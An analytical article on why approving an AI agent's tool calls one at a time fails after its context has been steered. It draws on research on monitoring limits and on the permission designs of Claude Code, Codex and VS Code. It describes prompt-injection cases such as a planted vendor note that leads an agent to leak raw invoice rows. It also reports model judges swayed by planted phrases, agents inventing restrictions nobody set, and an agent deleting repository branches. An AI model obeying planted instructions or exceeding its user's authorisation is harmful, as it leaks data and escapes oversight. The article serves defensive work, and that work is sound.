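# Why approving an AI agent's actions one at a time fails once its context has been steered

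## How an agent arrives at an action and where approval comes in

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. The model chooses a tool call (a request to search files or send an email, for example), reads the result, and repeats this until the task is done. Some calls can destroy data or send it to the wrong person, so the usual safeguard is per-action approval, in which an approver allows or blocks each risky call just before it runs. The approver can be a person, a fixed rule or another model.

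The model chooses each tool call based on its context, which is all the text it has at that moment: the user's instructions, the descriptions of its tools, the results of earlier calls, and any memory it keeps. Steering happens when something in the context moves the agent's plan away from what the user wanted, whether or not anyone intended it. Prompt injection is deliberate steering, in which someone plants instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page or an email. An approver either sees only the final call, without any of the context, or reads the whole context, including the words that steered the agent. The value of per-action approval depends on how much an approver can catch in each case.

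### The invoice task

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an external auditor "summary totals only". Partway through, the agent reads a vendor's note containing planted instructions, which lead it to copy raw invoice rows into a file, report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

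The user has permitted the email tool and approved the auditor as a recipient, and the file name is unremarkable, but sending the email would still do exactly what the user ruled out.

### From the request to the tool call

*Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of how developers build agents, reduces the agent loop to a cycle of perceiving, retrieving, planning, acting and observing. Engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic have published more detailed accounts of their own coding agents, Codex and Claude Code. From these accounts, we can tell at which steps anyone approves an action.

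The first text to enter the model's context usually describes what tools do and how to call them. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that Codex places tool definitions before the user's message in the prompt, and that these can include tools the user has connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. Under the specification's section on tools (Model Context Protocol, *Tools*, 2026), a client program fetches each server's list of tools, including their descriptions, before the model calls any of them. The specification also recommends that applications show the user which tools the model can reach and that a human be able to refuse a call. The approval prompt it recommends covers the operation but not the wording of the tool's description. A server can also change its list later, and the client then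 fetches the new one.

Next, Codex adds several messages followed by the user's request. These messages include a note on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask before running a command, and standing instructions gathered from several places.

Then the agent starts to look things up. The model outputs a tool call, the surrounding program runs it, and the program adds the result to the prompt before querying the model again. Most of this happens without approval. In Anthropic's permission table for Claude Code, shell commands and file edits need approval, but file reads and text searches don't, although reads outside the project's folders can still require it. If the vendor's note were among the project's files, the agent could open it without approval. The exemption is reasonable in that reading a file changes nothing on the disk, but it does change the context the model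 uses to generate its next call.

The model forms a plan as it works and revises it as results come in. Bolin points out that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it hands control back to the user, so the plan can drift a lot between approvals. Changes of plan rarely trigger a check of their own. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a setting in which a classifier approves actions in place of the user. The classifier is a second model that sorts proposed actions into safe and unsafe. Reads, searches and updates to the agent's to-do list never reach the classifier.

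The approver is asked to decide when the model proposes a call outside these exemptions. In Claude Code's manual mode, the approval prompt for a shell command shows a short description such as "Run the test suite", the command itself, and a choice between yes, no, and yes with a rule to stop asking about similar commands. The program around the model enforces the answer. Anthropic's documentation explains that instructions in the model's prompt shape what the model tries to do but don't change what the program allows. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) sorts the controls that users have over agents and finds that run-time approval is the only category that pauses the agent for a human decision.

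After the call runs, its result is added to the context without anyone approving what it contains, and the cycle starts again. If the call is refused, a rejection message is added to the context instead. According to Anthropic, the model then typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed.

In long sessions, an agent's context can be steered without an attacker. When the context fills up, Claude Code replaces older messages with a summary, which may omit specific instructions from early in the conversation, such as "summary totals only". Summaries can also add restrictions. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) examined summaries that agents wrote for their own later use and found that some contained restrictions nobody had set. One possible cause was a vague sentence in the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, saying that some actions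 need approval. The researchers replaced it with a sentence saying that only actions named in the rules or the user's request need approval, and compared 1,862 matched pairs of summaries. In 76 pairs the invented restriction appeared only under the vague sentence, and in 14 only under the precise one. An invented restriction mostly wastes time, but it still steers the agent, which follows a rule that came from its own notes.

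### What the approver needs in order to judge

At the end of the invoice task, the approver sees a request to send report.csv to the auditor. Hossain and colleagues, who later tested four versions of the approval prompt on 80 volunteers, divide the approver's judgement into three questions: what the user allowed, what exactly is about to happen, and how the earlier steps connect the two. A conventional prompt gives only part of the answer to the second question and no help with the other two. Printing the exact arguments of the call would confirm the file and the address, but it wouldn't show that the agent built the file from raw rows.

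A careful user who opened report.csv would probably notice that it contained rows instead of totals. But the prompt does not require the user to open the file, and doing so helps only when the problem is visible there. The user could not tell from a total that it included a confidential account.

If the approver sees the original request and a log of every step in order, it has the information it needs to judge the action, but it still has to find the relevant parts. The log may also contain the vendor's note, which a person might simply find odd but which could work as an instruction to a model acting as approver. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) raises this objection to using a second model to detect malicious text, since the detector must process the same untrusted content and earlier research has shown that such detectors can themselves be manipulated.

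Anthropic's classifier, by contrast, receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but no tool results, so the planted text never reaches it directly. Without those results, it cannot always determine where a value came from. If the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent found that name in a query or made it up. In the invoice task, it would still have the user's restriction and the calls that built report.csv. It might be able to infer the rest from those, depending on how clearly the calls showed what was being copied.

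### Four ways for an approval to fail

The invoice case combines several weaknesses that are worth considering separately, because fixing one can leave the others in place or make them worse.

An approval request, even for a short command, may leave out a fact the user needs to make the decision. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 field reports and attributes 31 of them in part to approval prompts that showed a command without its effect on the user's files. One example is a request to run a Python setup script, which looks routine even though approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. In principle, a prompt that showed the effect would fix this failure.

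A sequence of actions can be wrong even when no single action is. Copying invoice rows into a working file is harmless, and so is sending the auditor a file. Hossain and colleagues call the combination a cumulative violation, which an approver can recognise only by relating the proposed call to earlier steps in the trajectory, the whole sequence of the agent's steps and results in one run. They contrast it with a local violation, such as a transfer to a prohibited recipient, which is plain from the call and its arguments. Model Context Protocol (2026) similarly treats risk as a property of the session and not of any one server, because users combine tools from several servers in one session. A tool that reads private data, one that brings in untrusted text and one that can send data out may each be acceptable alone, but an agent with all three can send private data to whoever wrote the untrusted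 text.

In harder cases, even a complete trajectory looks innocent. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a scheduling assistant that may tell colleagues when its user is free or busy, but not why. It reads the calendar, proposes times and sends them, and each step passes review. But if the assistant offers different times when a busy slot is a confidential interview than when it is an ordinary meeting, its proposals depend on information it had no permission to disclose. An observer could detect this only by comparing the assistant's behaviour across situations.

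A request can also mislead because an agent that has already been steered wrote it. If the prompt for the invoice task described the attachment as "the reconciled summary", that wording would reflect the vendor's note's influence on the agent. A model working from a shifted plan will tend to describe each action as part of the job, even without intending to deceive. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tests the extreme case, an approver that decides from the agent's text whenever the prompt shows any. Its attack cases include claims of urgency and authority, and a sweeping deletion framed as routine. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose from its classifier's input so that the agent cannot talk the classifier into a bad decision. Giving an approver more information does not fix this problem if that information is the agent's own account of what it is doing.

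Finally, the approver may have stopped reading. An honest mistake by an agent with a clean context then gets through as easily as a steered action. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, and describes approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The 93% is weak evidence by itself, because most of the proposed actions may well deserve approval. The field reports are more direct evidence. In 80 of the 290, users had switched to approving everything automatically, and the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents in early summer 2026 and found that they tended strongly to rely on frequent prompts. Michael and Roesner consider this risky because overwhelmed users often grant more than they should.

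The remedies conflict. Adding the missing facts gives a tired approver more to read, and removing untrusted text so that it doesn't steer the approver can also remove the fact the approver needed.

### The case for checking at the action

For all this, there are good reasons to put a check exactly where per-action approval puts it. Planted text does no damage by sitting in a context. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* builds its definition of a violation on that observation:

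$$\text{Violation}_t = \text{Execute}(c_t) \wedge \neg\,\text{Permitted}_U(c_t \mid X_{<t})$$

Here $c_t$ is the tool call at step $t$, $U$ is the user's request, and $X_{<t}$ is the run up to that point. A violation occurs when a call executes that neither the request nor the legitimate work so far permits. An agent that reads a malicious note or drafts a malicious plan has not yet violated anything. A check just before execution is therefore the last chance to prevent harm, and it covers steering that entered at any earlier step. Reviewing the action afterward is a reasonable substitute when the agent edits files under version control, but it is much less useful when an email has already reached the auditor.

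A developer also cannot simply keep outside text from influencing the agent. Suppose a user asks an agent to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice. The agent must search to learn which file to send, so the search result has to shape the next call. The same result might also contain a request to send a copy to someone else. Identifying the file fills in a detail of what the user authorised, while the added request would extend it. A filter on incoming text has to tell these apart before it is clear what the agent will do with either, whereas a check at the moment of action can compare a specific call with the user's request.

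A check at this point also defends against dangerous actions whatever their cause, because it can block the call itself. Anthropic lists four possible causes: an overeager agent that goes further than the user would approve, an honest mistake about what an action will affect, prompt injection, and a misaligned model pursuing a goal of its own. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, an agent deleted remote branches of a code repository after misinterpreting an instruction. A scanner for planted instructions would not have prevented this.

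Some actions are obviously wrong. Anthropic gives the example of a file that tells an agent to send the user's stored credentials to an outside address. An approver who has never seen the file can still refuse this action, because nothing in the user's request calls for it.

Permission depends on $X_{<t}$, so an approver who sees only $c_t$ lacks one of the inputs to the decision. How much this matters depends on the attack. If the vendor's note had given a stranger's address for the invoice rows, the approver could have refused based on the address alone. When the recipient is the auditor, the address looks right, and the reason to refuse is how the agent made the file.

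## What theory says a check on single actions can enforce

Suppose the agent in the invoice task had ignored the vendor's note, written only the totals to report.csv and then asked to send the file to the auditor. The approval prompt would have been identical to the one shown after the agent obeyed the planted instructions. An approver who sees only the prompt must give both requests the same answer, and that answer will be wrong for one of them.

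Expertise does not help, because the two requests are identical. Take 1,000 such requests, 20 of which come from steered runs. Approving them all lets through 20 harmful actions, and refusing them all blocks 980 good ones. Refusing half of them at random would stop about 10 harmful actions and block about 490 good ones. Whatever share the approver refuses, it blocks an average of 49 good actions for each harmful one it stops. That ratio could be acceptable when the action might delete a company's only backup, but nobody would accept it in an email tool.

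Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, proves more generally that for any fixed body of information and rate of missed violations, there is a minimum rate of false blocks that no rule or combination of rules using that information can beat. More information never raises this minimum, although a particular approver may use it badly.

Ray also tested the argument on language models, using 123 tool calls from AgentDojo, a public benchmark of agent tasks and planted instructions. Each call appeared in two versions with the same action and instruction text. In one, the instruction came from the user. In the other, it came from a tool's output, which had no authority to give instructions. A model that sees only the action can do no better than chance at identifying the unauthorised version. With the context added, a 0.5-billion-parameter model still scored 0.500 because it rated both versions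 of every call the same. A 3-billion-parameter model scored 0.561 and a 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.967. Context can therefore help an approver tell two histories apart, but only if the approver is able to use it. Ray also told the models which text came from the user and which came from a tool, but real logs can leave this unclear.

### What a monitor of one run can enforce

An approver with a record of the earlier steps can enforce more. Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) works out the limits of what a monitor can enforce when it observes every step of one run of a program and can stop the program before its next step. The monitor has no information about what the program would do later, or what it would have done with other inputs.

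Schneider proved that such a monitor can enforce a policy only if the policy meets three conditions. Whether a run complies must depend on that run alone. A violation must be final, so that no later step could make up for it, since the program might end at any moment. And every violation must show after a finite number of steps. Computer scientists call policies of this kind safety properties, a term that has nothing to do with how much harm a violation causes. In symbols, a set $S$ of permitted runs is a safety property if

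$$\sigma \notin S \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i \;\; \forall \tau : \; \sigma_{\le i}\,\tau \notin S$$

Here $\sigma$ is a run, $\sigma_{\le i}$ is its first $i$ steps, and $\tau$ is any continuation. If a run breaks the policy, then for some $i$ its first $i$ steps already break it, and so does every continuation of those steps.

Access control is a safety property, because the violation is complete as soon as someone attempts a forbidden operation. A rule that a program may send no messages after reading a file is also a safety property, but a guarantee that customers receive what they have paid for is not. Once a seller has taken a payment, a monitor can block every action except delivery, but it cannot make the seller deliver.

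An approver who can only allow or refuse is in the same position. Ray's example is a rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. Refusing the payment would block runs in which the confirmation would have followed, and once the payment has gone through, refusing later actions can't undo it. The same limit applies when steering makes an agent leave something out. If a planted note leads the agent to skip a warning about a disputed invoice, there may be no tool call to refuse.

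A monitor cannot enforce some safety properties either. The rule that every request must get a response within three seconds is a safety property because any violation shows in finite time, but a monitor cannot enforce it because it cannot stop the clock. Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), therefore separate the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. In one of their examples, nobody may log in for three time units after a failure. A monitor can enforce this by refusing the login, even though it cannot prevent the failure.

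Many coding agents read files without asking for approval, so their approver cannot enforce "do not open the salary file". If the approver has a record of the reads, it can still enforce "send nothing outside after opening the salary file".

When a policy is not enforceable, a monitor can still enforce a stricter one that is. Schneider points out that the stricter policy may also rule out harmless runs. In the extreme case, it permits no runs at all.

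### Checks that carry history

Schneider's rule against sending after reading needs one bit of memory, which records whether the program has read a file. Without that bit, a message looks the same before and after the read, and the approver again faces 1,000 identical requests. A check made at the moment of action can therefore also use information about earlier actions.

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, make this the basis of a general scheme, in which each policy $j$ is a function

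$$\pi_j(A, P_i, s^*, \Sigma) \to [0,1]$$

where $A$ is the agent's identity, $P_i$ is the path it has taken so far, $s^*$ is the action it proposes, and $\Sigma$ is a record shared across all of an organisation's agents. The output is the probability that the action would violate the policy. Ordinary access control is the special case that uses only the agent's identity and the type of action. If an agent may read a database and may send email, access control has no way to forbid the one after the other.

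An agent's path can run to thousands of steps, but checking most policies requires only a few facts from it, which the system can update as the agent works. Kaptein and colleagues describe a policy that scores each external message by the most sensitive data the agent has touched. If the scale ends at 4, every outside email the agent sends after opening a level-3 file would score 0.75. Checking other rules requires the record shared across agents. For example, if a bank must keep deal information from its traders, two agents can together breach that barrier while each stays within its own permissions.

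The scheme combines the policies into one score, the probability that an action violates at least one of them:

$$v_i = 1 - \prod_j (1 - \pi_j)$$

Under this formula, ten policies that each give an action a 10% chance of being a violation combine to give a 65% chance, so a large set of mild rules can block an action that no single rule would. Kaptein and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem, along with the lack of enough labelled runs to turn the scores into real probabilities. Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, but others have built similar checks. Agent-C, the system in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), has a rule language with terms such as Before and After for specifying the order of tool calls.

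The invoice task shows what a useful history has to contain. The monitor that Hossain and colleagues built keeps a record of each file's ancestry, and a new file inherits the ancestry of everything that went into it:

$$\mathcal{L}(z') \supseteq \bigcup_{i=1}^{k} \mathcal{L}(z_i)$$

Here $z'$ is the new file and $z_1, \ldots, z_k$ are its inputs. With this record, the monitor can connect report.csv to the raw invoice rows. But the totals that the user asked for also come from those rows, so a rule based on ancestry alone would block the legitimate file too. The monitor must also account for what the agent did to the rows. In Hossain and colleagues' design, it compares the restriction with how the agent derived the file, and returns "unknown" when the record has gaps.

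*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), a study of such rules on existing benchmarks, concludes that rules with access to relations and timing can discriminate better but then depend on parts of the record that an attacker can influence. For example, a rule that allows payments only to account numbers from an earlier invoice gives no protection if the attacker wrote the invoice.

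Ray measured how easily planted text can sway a model acting as approver. He added one 16-token phrase to the text that 11 model judges read and left the underlying violations unchanged. For 8 of the 11, the share of violations missed rose by 20 to 60 percentage points.

### Violations that no single run contains

Schneider's first condition was that compliance must depend on one run alone, and some policies about information fail it. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) describes a program that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, choosing freely among the three. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. A second program always outputs the secret bit and so reveals it. An observer who sees a single run print a 1 cannot tell which of the two programs produced it.

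Clarkson and Schneider call policies of this broader kind hyperproperties. An ordinary policy is a set of permitted runs, whereas a hyperproperty is a set of permitted systems, each consisting of all the runs it can produce. A policy is a $k$-safety hyperproperty if every violation can be proved with at most $k$ partial runs. Ordinary safety properties are 1-safety. Many rules against leaking secrets are 2-safety, because two runs that differ only in the secret but produce different public outputs prove a violation.

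Pandey and colleagues apply this theory to agents. They divide what a user authorises into five parts:

- **Intent:** the agent's actions stay within the user's task.
- **Purpose:** what the agent discloses depends only on information that the task entitles it to use.
- **Provenance:** outputs do not draw on untrusted or outside sources in forbidden ways.
- **Consent:** disclosures stay within what the user agreed to, both one at a time and in total.
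- **Delegation:** the agent uses authority passed on to it only after a fresh check that the authority still holds.

They then divide these parts into eight classes of violation and arrange monitors in levels, each adding something the monitor can observe.

| Rung | What the monitor can newly observe | What it can newly detect |
|---|---|---|
| P0 | Nothing beyond a black-box view | Nothing |
| P1 | An approximation of the user's intent | Actions outside the task |
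| P2 | Information-flow and purpose labels | Disclosures with the wrong purpose label |
| P3 | A graph of where data came from | Outputs from forbidden sources |
| P4 | Consent for each action | Single disclosures beyond consent |
| P5 | Delegated authority and when it was last checked | Use of authority without a fresh check |
| P5+ | Running totals of what the agent has disclosed | Disclosures that exceed consent only in sum |
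| P6 | Transfers between domains | Labelled data reaching a forbidden output, with some false alarms |
| P7 | Other runs of the same agent | Disclosures that depend on unauthorised information |

The last class is the one in the calendar example, where an assistant may reveal when its user is busy but not why. In one run, a busy slot is an ordinary meeting and the assistant offers 10 o'clock. In another, the same slot is a confidential interview and it offers 11 o'clock. Both times are free in both runs, so each offer is fine by itself. The purpose rule requires, for every two runs $t$ and $t'$ of the agent, that

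$$\text{low}(t)=\text{low}(t') \,\wedge\, D(\text{hi}(t))=D(\text{hi}(t')) \;\Rightarrow\; \alpha(\text{obs}(t))=\alpha(\text{obs}(t'))$$

$\text{low}$ covers the task and other ordinary inputs, and $\text{hi}$ covers the sensitive context, here the full calendar. $D$ reduces that context to what the assistant may use, which is whether each slot is free. $\text{obs}$ is what the assistant discloses, and $\alpha$ keeps the parts of it that matter to the policy, such as the times offered. Two runs with the same task and the same free slots must offer the same times.

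No ordinary monitor can enforce this rule, because the rule compares runs with each other. A single run can only be compared with itself, and it always discloses the same thing as itself, so every run complies when taken alone. A monitor that never raises a false alarm cannot flag a compliant run, so it cannot flag any run. It therefore misses every violation, however capable its model and however complete its log.

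This proof relies heavily on the condition about false alarms. Without that condition, a monitor could catch every such leak by blocking all proposals once the assistant has seen why a slot is busy, but then the assistant could hardly schedule anything. Pandey and colleagues conclude that a designer who wants to detect these leaks must accept false alarms, audit the agent offline across different contexts, or compare runs while the agent is in use.

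Comparing runs is difficult because language models choose partly at random. An assistant might offer 10 o'clock one day and 11 o'clock the next by chance. Detecting a leak therefore means testing whether the secret changes how often the assistant offers each time slot, which takes many runs. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) shows that the number needed grows with the inverse square of the effect, so a leak half as strong takes about four times as many runs to detect.

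### Nine model judges and a live agent

Pandey and colleagues tested nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on the calendar violation. They wrote ten scenarios with different slots, hidden reasons and wording, and ran each three times. When the models judged one action at a time, eight blocked nothing in 30 trials. The ninth, Kimi-K2.6, blocked an action in 3 of 30. It also blocked one in 1 of 30 harmless control trials, so its few refusals probably reflect general caution. When the same models saw both runs together, eight flagged the violation in all 30 trials, and Llama-4-Maverick flagged it in 17.

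The approvals were correct because each run was acceptable by itself, and blocking one would have been a false alarm. The experiment adds to the proof by showing that most current models can recognise the violation when shown the right two runs side by side. The researchers had prepared those pairs in advance. An organisation would have to produce the second run itself, with the same free slots and a different hidden reason.

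A separate experiment tested whether a real agent leaks in this way. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not leak in 80 scheduling runs, which puts the rate below about 3.7% with 95% confidence. An early analysis had reported a statistically significant leak. When the researchers read the raw outputs, they found that the agent had offered the same slots in both conditions and that their software had been counting a word that happened to differ. Comparing runs can therefore give a false result if the comparison measures the wrong part of the output.

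In the live-agent experiment, Pandey and colleagues tested a violation that a monitor of one run can catch. They gave Qwen3-30B a calendar task in which each disclosure was permissible but the total could exceed what the user had agreed to. With no guard, the agent exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs. With a guard that compared each action with the task's purpose, it did so in 20, a difference well within chance. With a guard that kept a running total of disclosures, it never did, and that guard blocked nothing in two sets of 60 harmless runs. A second agent, Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit under any condition.

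The design nearly guarantees the zero, because the cumulative guard enforced the same limit that defined a failure. The 20 is more informative. The guard that checked actions one by one was given the purpose of the task but made almost no difference, because no single action revealed the excess. The cumulative guard worked because someone had already expressed the user's consent as a limit that software could check, which users seldom do.

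### How much a single run gives away

Pandey and colleagues' theorem is all or nothing, but real leaks are often partly visible. Xu measures how visible they are. The measure of success is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of clean runs that a monitor approves and the share of violating runs that it blocks. Approving everything scores 50%, and so does refusing everything. For any monitor that sees one run at a time,

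$$\text{balanced accuracy} \le \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{TV}(P_0, P_1)$$

where $P_0$ and $P_1$ are the probability distributions of what the monitor sees in clean and in violating runs. TV is the total variation distance between them, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of observations. It is 0 when clean and violating runs look exactly alike, and 1 when they never overlap.

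The bound follows from the definition of TV. If $A$ is the set of runs that the monitor approves, the monitor's balanced accuracy is $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12[P_0(A) - P_1(A)]$, and the difference in brackets is at most TV.

With a TV of 0.2, no monitor can score above 60%. Suppose that one steered request in five carries a sign that never appears on an innocent one, and that the rest look the same as innocent ones. Among the 1,000 requests, the best monitor would then stop 4 of the 20 harmful actions (20%) and allow all 980 good ones (100%), for an average of 60%. The identical requests at the start have a TV of 0, so no monitor can score above 50% on them.

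Xu tested how close language models come to the bound. An assistant that serves many customers answers a request for a personal detail with either the customer's own information or someone else's. If both values come from the same pool, such as two ordinary addresses, nothing in the answer reveals the leak. If the assistant gives a blood type as a delivery address, the leak is obvious. By mixing the two cases, Xu could set the TV to any value.

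At a TV of 0, nine models scored about 50%, as the bound requires. At a TV of 1, a 20-line program that looks up the permitted values scores 100%, but the models averaged 60.9% and the best reached 70%. Individual models fell short by 30 to 49 points, with no clear relation to their capability. Telling seven of the models to check whether the value was of the right kind raised their average from 58.9% to 83.8%, so much of the shortfall came from not knowing what to look for. The same instruction changed nothing at a TV of 0. The models ranged from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, all well behind the best models of late 2026. The size of the gap may therefore be out of date, but the bound does not depend on the model.

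When a single run didn't contain enough information to judge, the models did better only when given a second run. Xu asked them to imagine what the assistant would have said if the other customer's data had been different, and to compare that with the real answer. They scored 50.4%, and the imagined value matched the true one only 1.2% of the time. They averaged 65.8% when given a second run that had actually taken place, and 90.0% when also given an explicit rule for comparing the two runs. When Xu lengthened the transcripts from 2 turns to 64, the models' scores on single runs stayed at about 50%.

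Using a second run also requires choosing what to compare. When the models were told to compare only the detail the customer had asked for, they caught 99.7% of leaks in that detail but just 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the answer. When they were told to treat any difference as a leak, they caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere but flagged 75.7% of clean traffic, because the assistant rarely words an answer the same way twice.

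### How far the limits reach

The impossibility result covers one of the eight classes on Pandey and colleagues' ladder. A monitor of one run can detect the other seven if it observes enough, although for one of them it must accept some false alarms. The violation in the invoice task is detectable in principle because the agent builds a file from raw rows and then sends it within a single run. The obstacle is the missing record, which is an engineering problem.

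Ordinary approval prompts sit at the bottom of the ladder, where a monitor detects none of the eight classes. That ranking seems too low for people approving actions on their own tasks, who can often spot a request unrelated to what they asked for. The model judges could do this too. Looking at one action at a time, all nine blocked an injected attempt to forward information to an outsider in 30 out of 30 trials. Pandey and colleagues also placed existing defences on the ladder from their published designs, without running them. They put CaMeL and Fides, two systems that track where data came from, at P5 and P6.

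Xu separates the logical result from the statistical one. A single run can never prove a leak, but it can still carry evidence of one. If leaking runs tend to look different from clean ones, an approver who accepts some false alarms can stop many of the leaking ones. The theorem rules out certainty, and how well an approver can do without it depends on the TV in each setting, which nobody knows outside a constructed test.

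The theory overstates what a check can enforce in one respect. Error rates on separate decisions do not determine how a run will end, because a blocked agent can carry on. Ray describes two systems whose checks make identical errors and whose agents behave identically until they are blocked. One agent then stops, while the other proposes a new violation. In Ray's experiments with a live agent, a check that blocked 78% of calls cut successful attacks from 45 of 949 runs to 4, but the share of tasks completed fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. A more lenient check, which blocked 12% of calls, was tested in paired runs of 389 tasks. In these, 29 attacks succeeded only without the check and 22 succeeded only with it, so it may have caused almost as many successful attacks as it prevented.

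All of these limits concern detection. A developer can instead prevent the calendar leak by having the assistant write its proposals from a version of the calendar that shows only which slots are free. The times it offers then cannot depend on why the other slots are busy, so a monitor has no leak to detect. Pandey and colleagues note that this takes an extra run of the agent and loses any benefit the hidden details might have brought. For example, the assistant will not offer to move a reminder to water the plants if it can see only that the slot is busy.

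## Where agent products and frameworks place their checks

Anyone who builds an agent has to decide which steps pause for approval, what the approver sees, and whether anyone examines incoming text. The table below compares these choices in Claude Code, Codex and the agent in Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's code editor. It draws on Anthropic's guide to permission modes and Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*, both as of November 2026, and on OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* and *Auto-review* from mid-2026. In the table, "workspace" means the folder in which the agent is working.

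| Question | Claude Code | Codex | VS Code agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a pause? | Manual mode: most file edits, shell commands and network use. Auto mode: a classifier reviews riskier actions and seldom involves the user | Edits outside the workspace, network access, and outside tools that declare side effects | Tool calls, web addresses and terminal commands that the user's settings do not already allow |
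| Which steps are exempt? | File reads and searches; in auto mode, also most edits in the workspace | Reads, edits and routine commands in the workspace | Common read-only terminal commands |
| What does the approver see? | User: the command and a short description. Classifier: the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, without their results | User: the request. Reviewer model, if switched on: the request and a short transcript with tool outputs | The tool's name and inputs, or the web address |
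| Does anything screen incoming content? | A scan flags suspicious tool results before the model reads them | Web searches use a stored index by default, instead of live pages | The user can review a tool's result before it enters the context |
| Can the user approve a plan? | Yes, in plan mode | A read-only mode allows planning without changes | Sessions that run Claude have a plan mode |
| What happens when a second agent takes over work? | In auto mode, the classifier checks the assignment, each action and the final report | The user can see the second agent's approval prompts | No separate check described |

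These arrangements change quickly. OpenAI's June documentation described a strict Codex setting called "untrusted", which ran only known-safe reads without asking. OpenAI had retired it by the end of August, according to *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (Vaughan, 2026). Anthropic introduced Claude Code's auto mode as a preview in March 2026 and made it generally available in July (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, Anthropic, 2026). Since version 2.1.283, interactive Claude Code sessions in a terminal or VS Code start in auto mode, so a model now makes most approval decisions unless the user chooses otherwise. Codex and VS Code still send approval requests to the user by default.

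Documentation shows what a product offers, which may differ from what people use. Codex once had a flag, `--full-auto`, that let the agent work in its folder without approval prompts. OpenAI never listed it in the help text, but according to Vaughan, many people used it in scripts because it was the easiest way to let the agent run by itself.

Documentation also gives little information about how well a check works, although vendors admit some weaknesses. Microsoft calls its rules for approving terminal commands "a best-effort convenience, not a security boundary", partly because the software can misread a command. In some VS Code sessions, the program approves read-only commands before it applies the user's rules, so a user whose rules require a prompt for such a command may never see one.

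### Tools that describe their own risk

Many outside tools reach these agents through MCP. Its specification only recommends human approval, so each application decides when to ask.

Codex uses labels attached to tools to help decide when to request the user's approval. It always requests approval before calling a tool labelled destructive, even if the tool is also labelled read-only. This works only if the tool's developer has labelled it honestly. Claude Code also reads a label that makes it prompt the user even if the user has a rule allowing the tool. A dishonest developer gains nothing by using this label, because it can only add a prompt, but can still leave it out.

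VS Code lists tools by source and lets users approve each tool separately or tick one box to trust every tool from an MCP server. Ticking the box saves a lot of clicking, but users are then deciding whether to trust whoever runs the server instead of judging specific actions.

### What leaves the agent and what enters it

All three products have far more rules about what an agent does than about what it reads. Anthropic lists dozens of actions that auto mode blocks by default, many of which would send something out, such as putting secrets in a public code repository or posting a link to a sharing service when the link contains the data. For incoming material, it describes a single scan of tool results. Codex's optional reviewer model likewise checks for destructive actions, weakened security, credential searches and private data going to untrusted destinations.

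*Permission modes*, from the data company Snowflake, describes a similar check in its agent CoCo. A classifier compares each action with the user's requests and the agent's earlier actions. If the classifier fails, CoCo asks the user, whereas Claude Code usually blocks an action when it gets no verdict.

Volume is probably one practical reason for the imbalance. An agent may read hundreds of files and pages for every message it sends, and few users would tolerate an approval prompt for each read.

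By default, Codex's web search returns results from an index that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages. OpenAI says this reduces exposure to prompt injection but still advises users to treat the results as untrusted. It imposes the same restriction on its own staff's use of Codex. However, giving Codex full access to the computer switches search to live pages by default, so the setting that removes approval prompts also exposes the agent to more untrusted text.

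Network access controls that block a website stop an agent from both sending data there and reading instructions from it. But a user's approval of a site is little evidence that the text on it is safe. A user may have good reason to trust a large code-hosting site with a request, even though strangers write most of its pages.

VS Code has a check that separates these two decisions. It works in what Microsoft calls the Local harness, a harness being the program that runs the model's tool calls. Fetching a web page there takes two approvals:

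- **Request approval** allows the agent to contact the address. It protects against sending data to an untrusted site, since a web address can itself contain data.
- **Response approval** allows the text that came back into the agent's context. It is meant to help prevent prompt injection.

Users approve requests and responses separately. If a site is on the user's list of trusted domains, the agent can contact it without asking, but the user must still review what comes back unless they have also allowed responses from that site. For example, a user could allow all requests to a company's support pages but still review every response.

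If the vendor's note in the invoice task were a web page, the user could keep it out of the context through response approval, which an approver who sees only the final email cannot do. But the user would have to notice the planted instructions in a page that might be long and otherwise ordinary, and would have to check every page the agent fetched in the same way. Response approval also would not stop a note that is already among the project's files.

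Microsoft plans to remove the Local harness in February 2027. In the Copilot harness that replaces it, approving a web fetch covers the site the agent contacts, and Microsoft describes the two-step procedure only for the Local harness. VS Code's general tool settings still distinguish running a tool without asking from adding its result to the context without review. Meanwhile, agents in VS Code have more to read, because by July 2026 GitHub had turned on browser tools by default, which let an agent navigate live websites and add what it finds to the chat (GitHub, 2026).

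### Approvals that outlast the action

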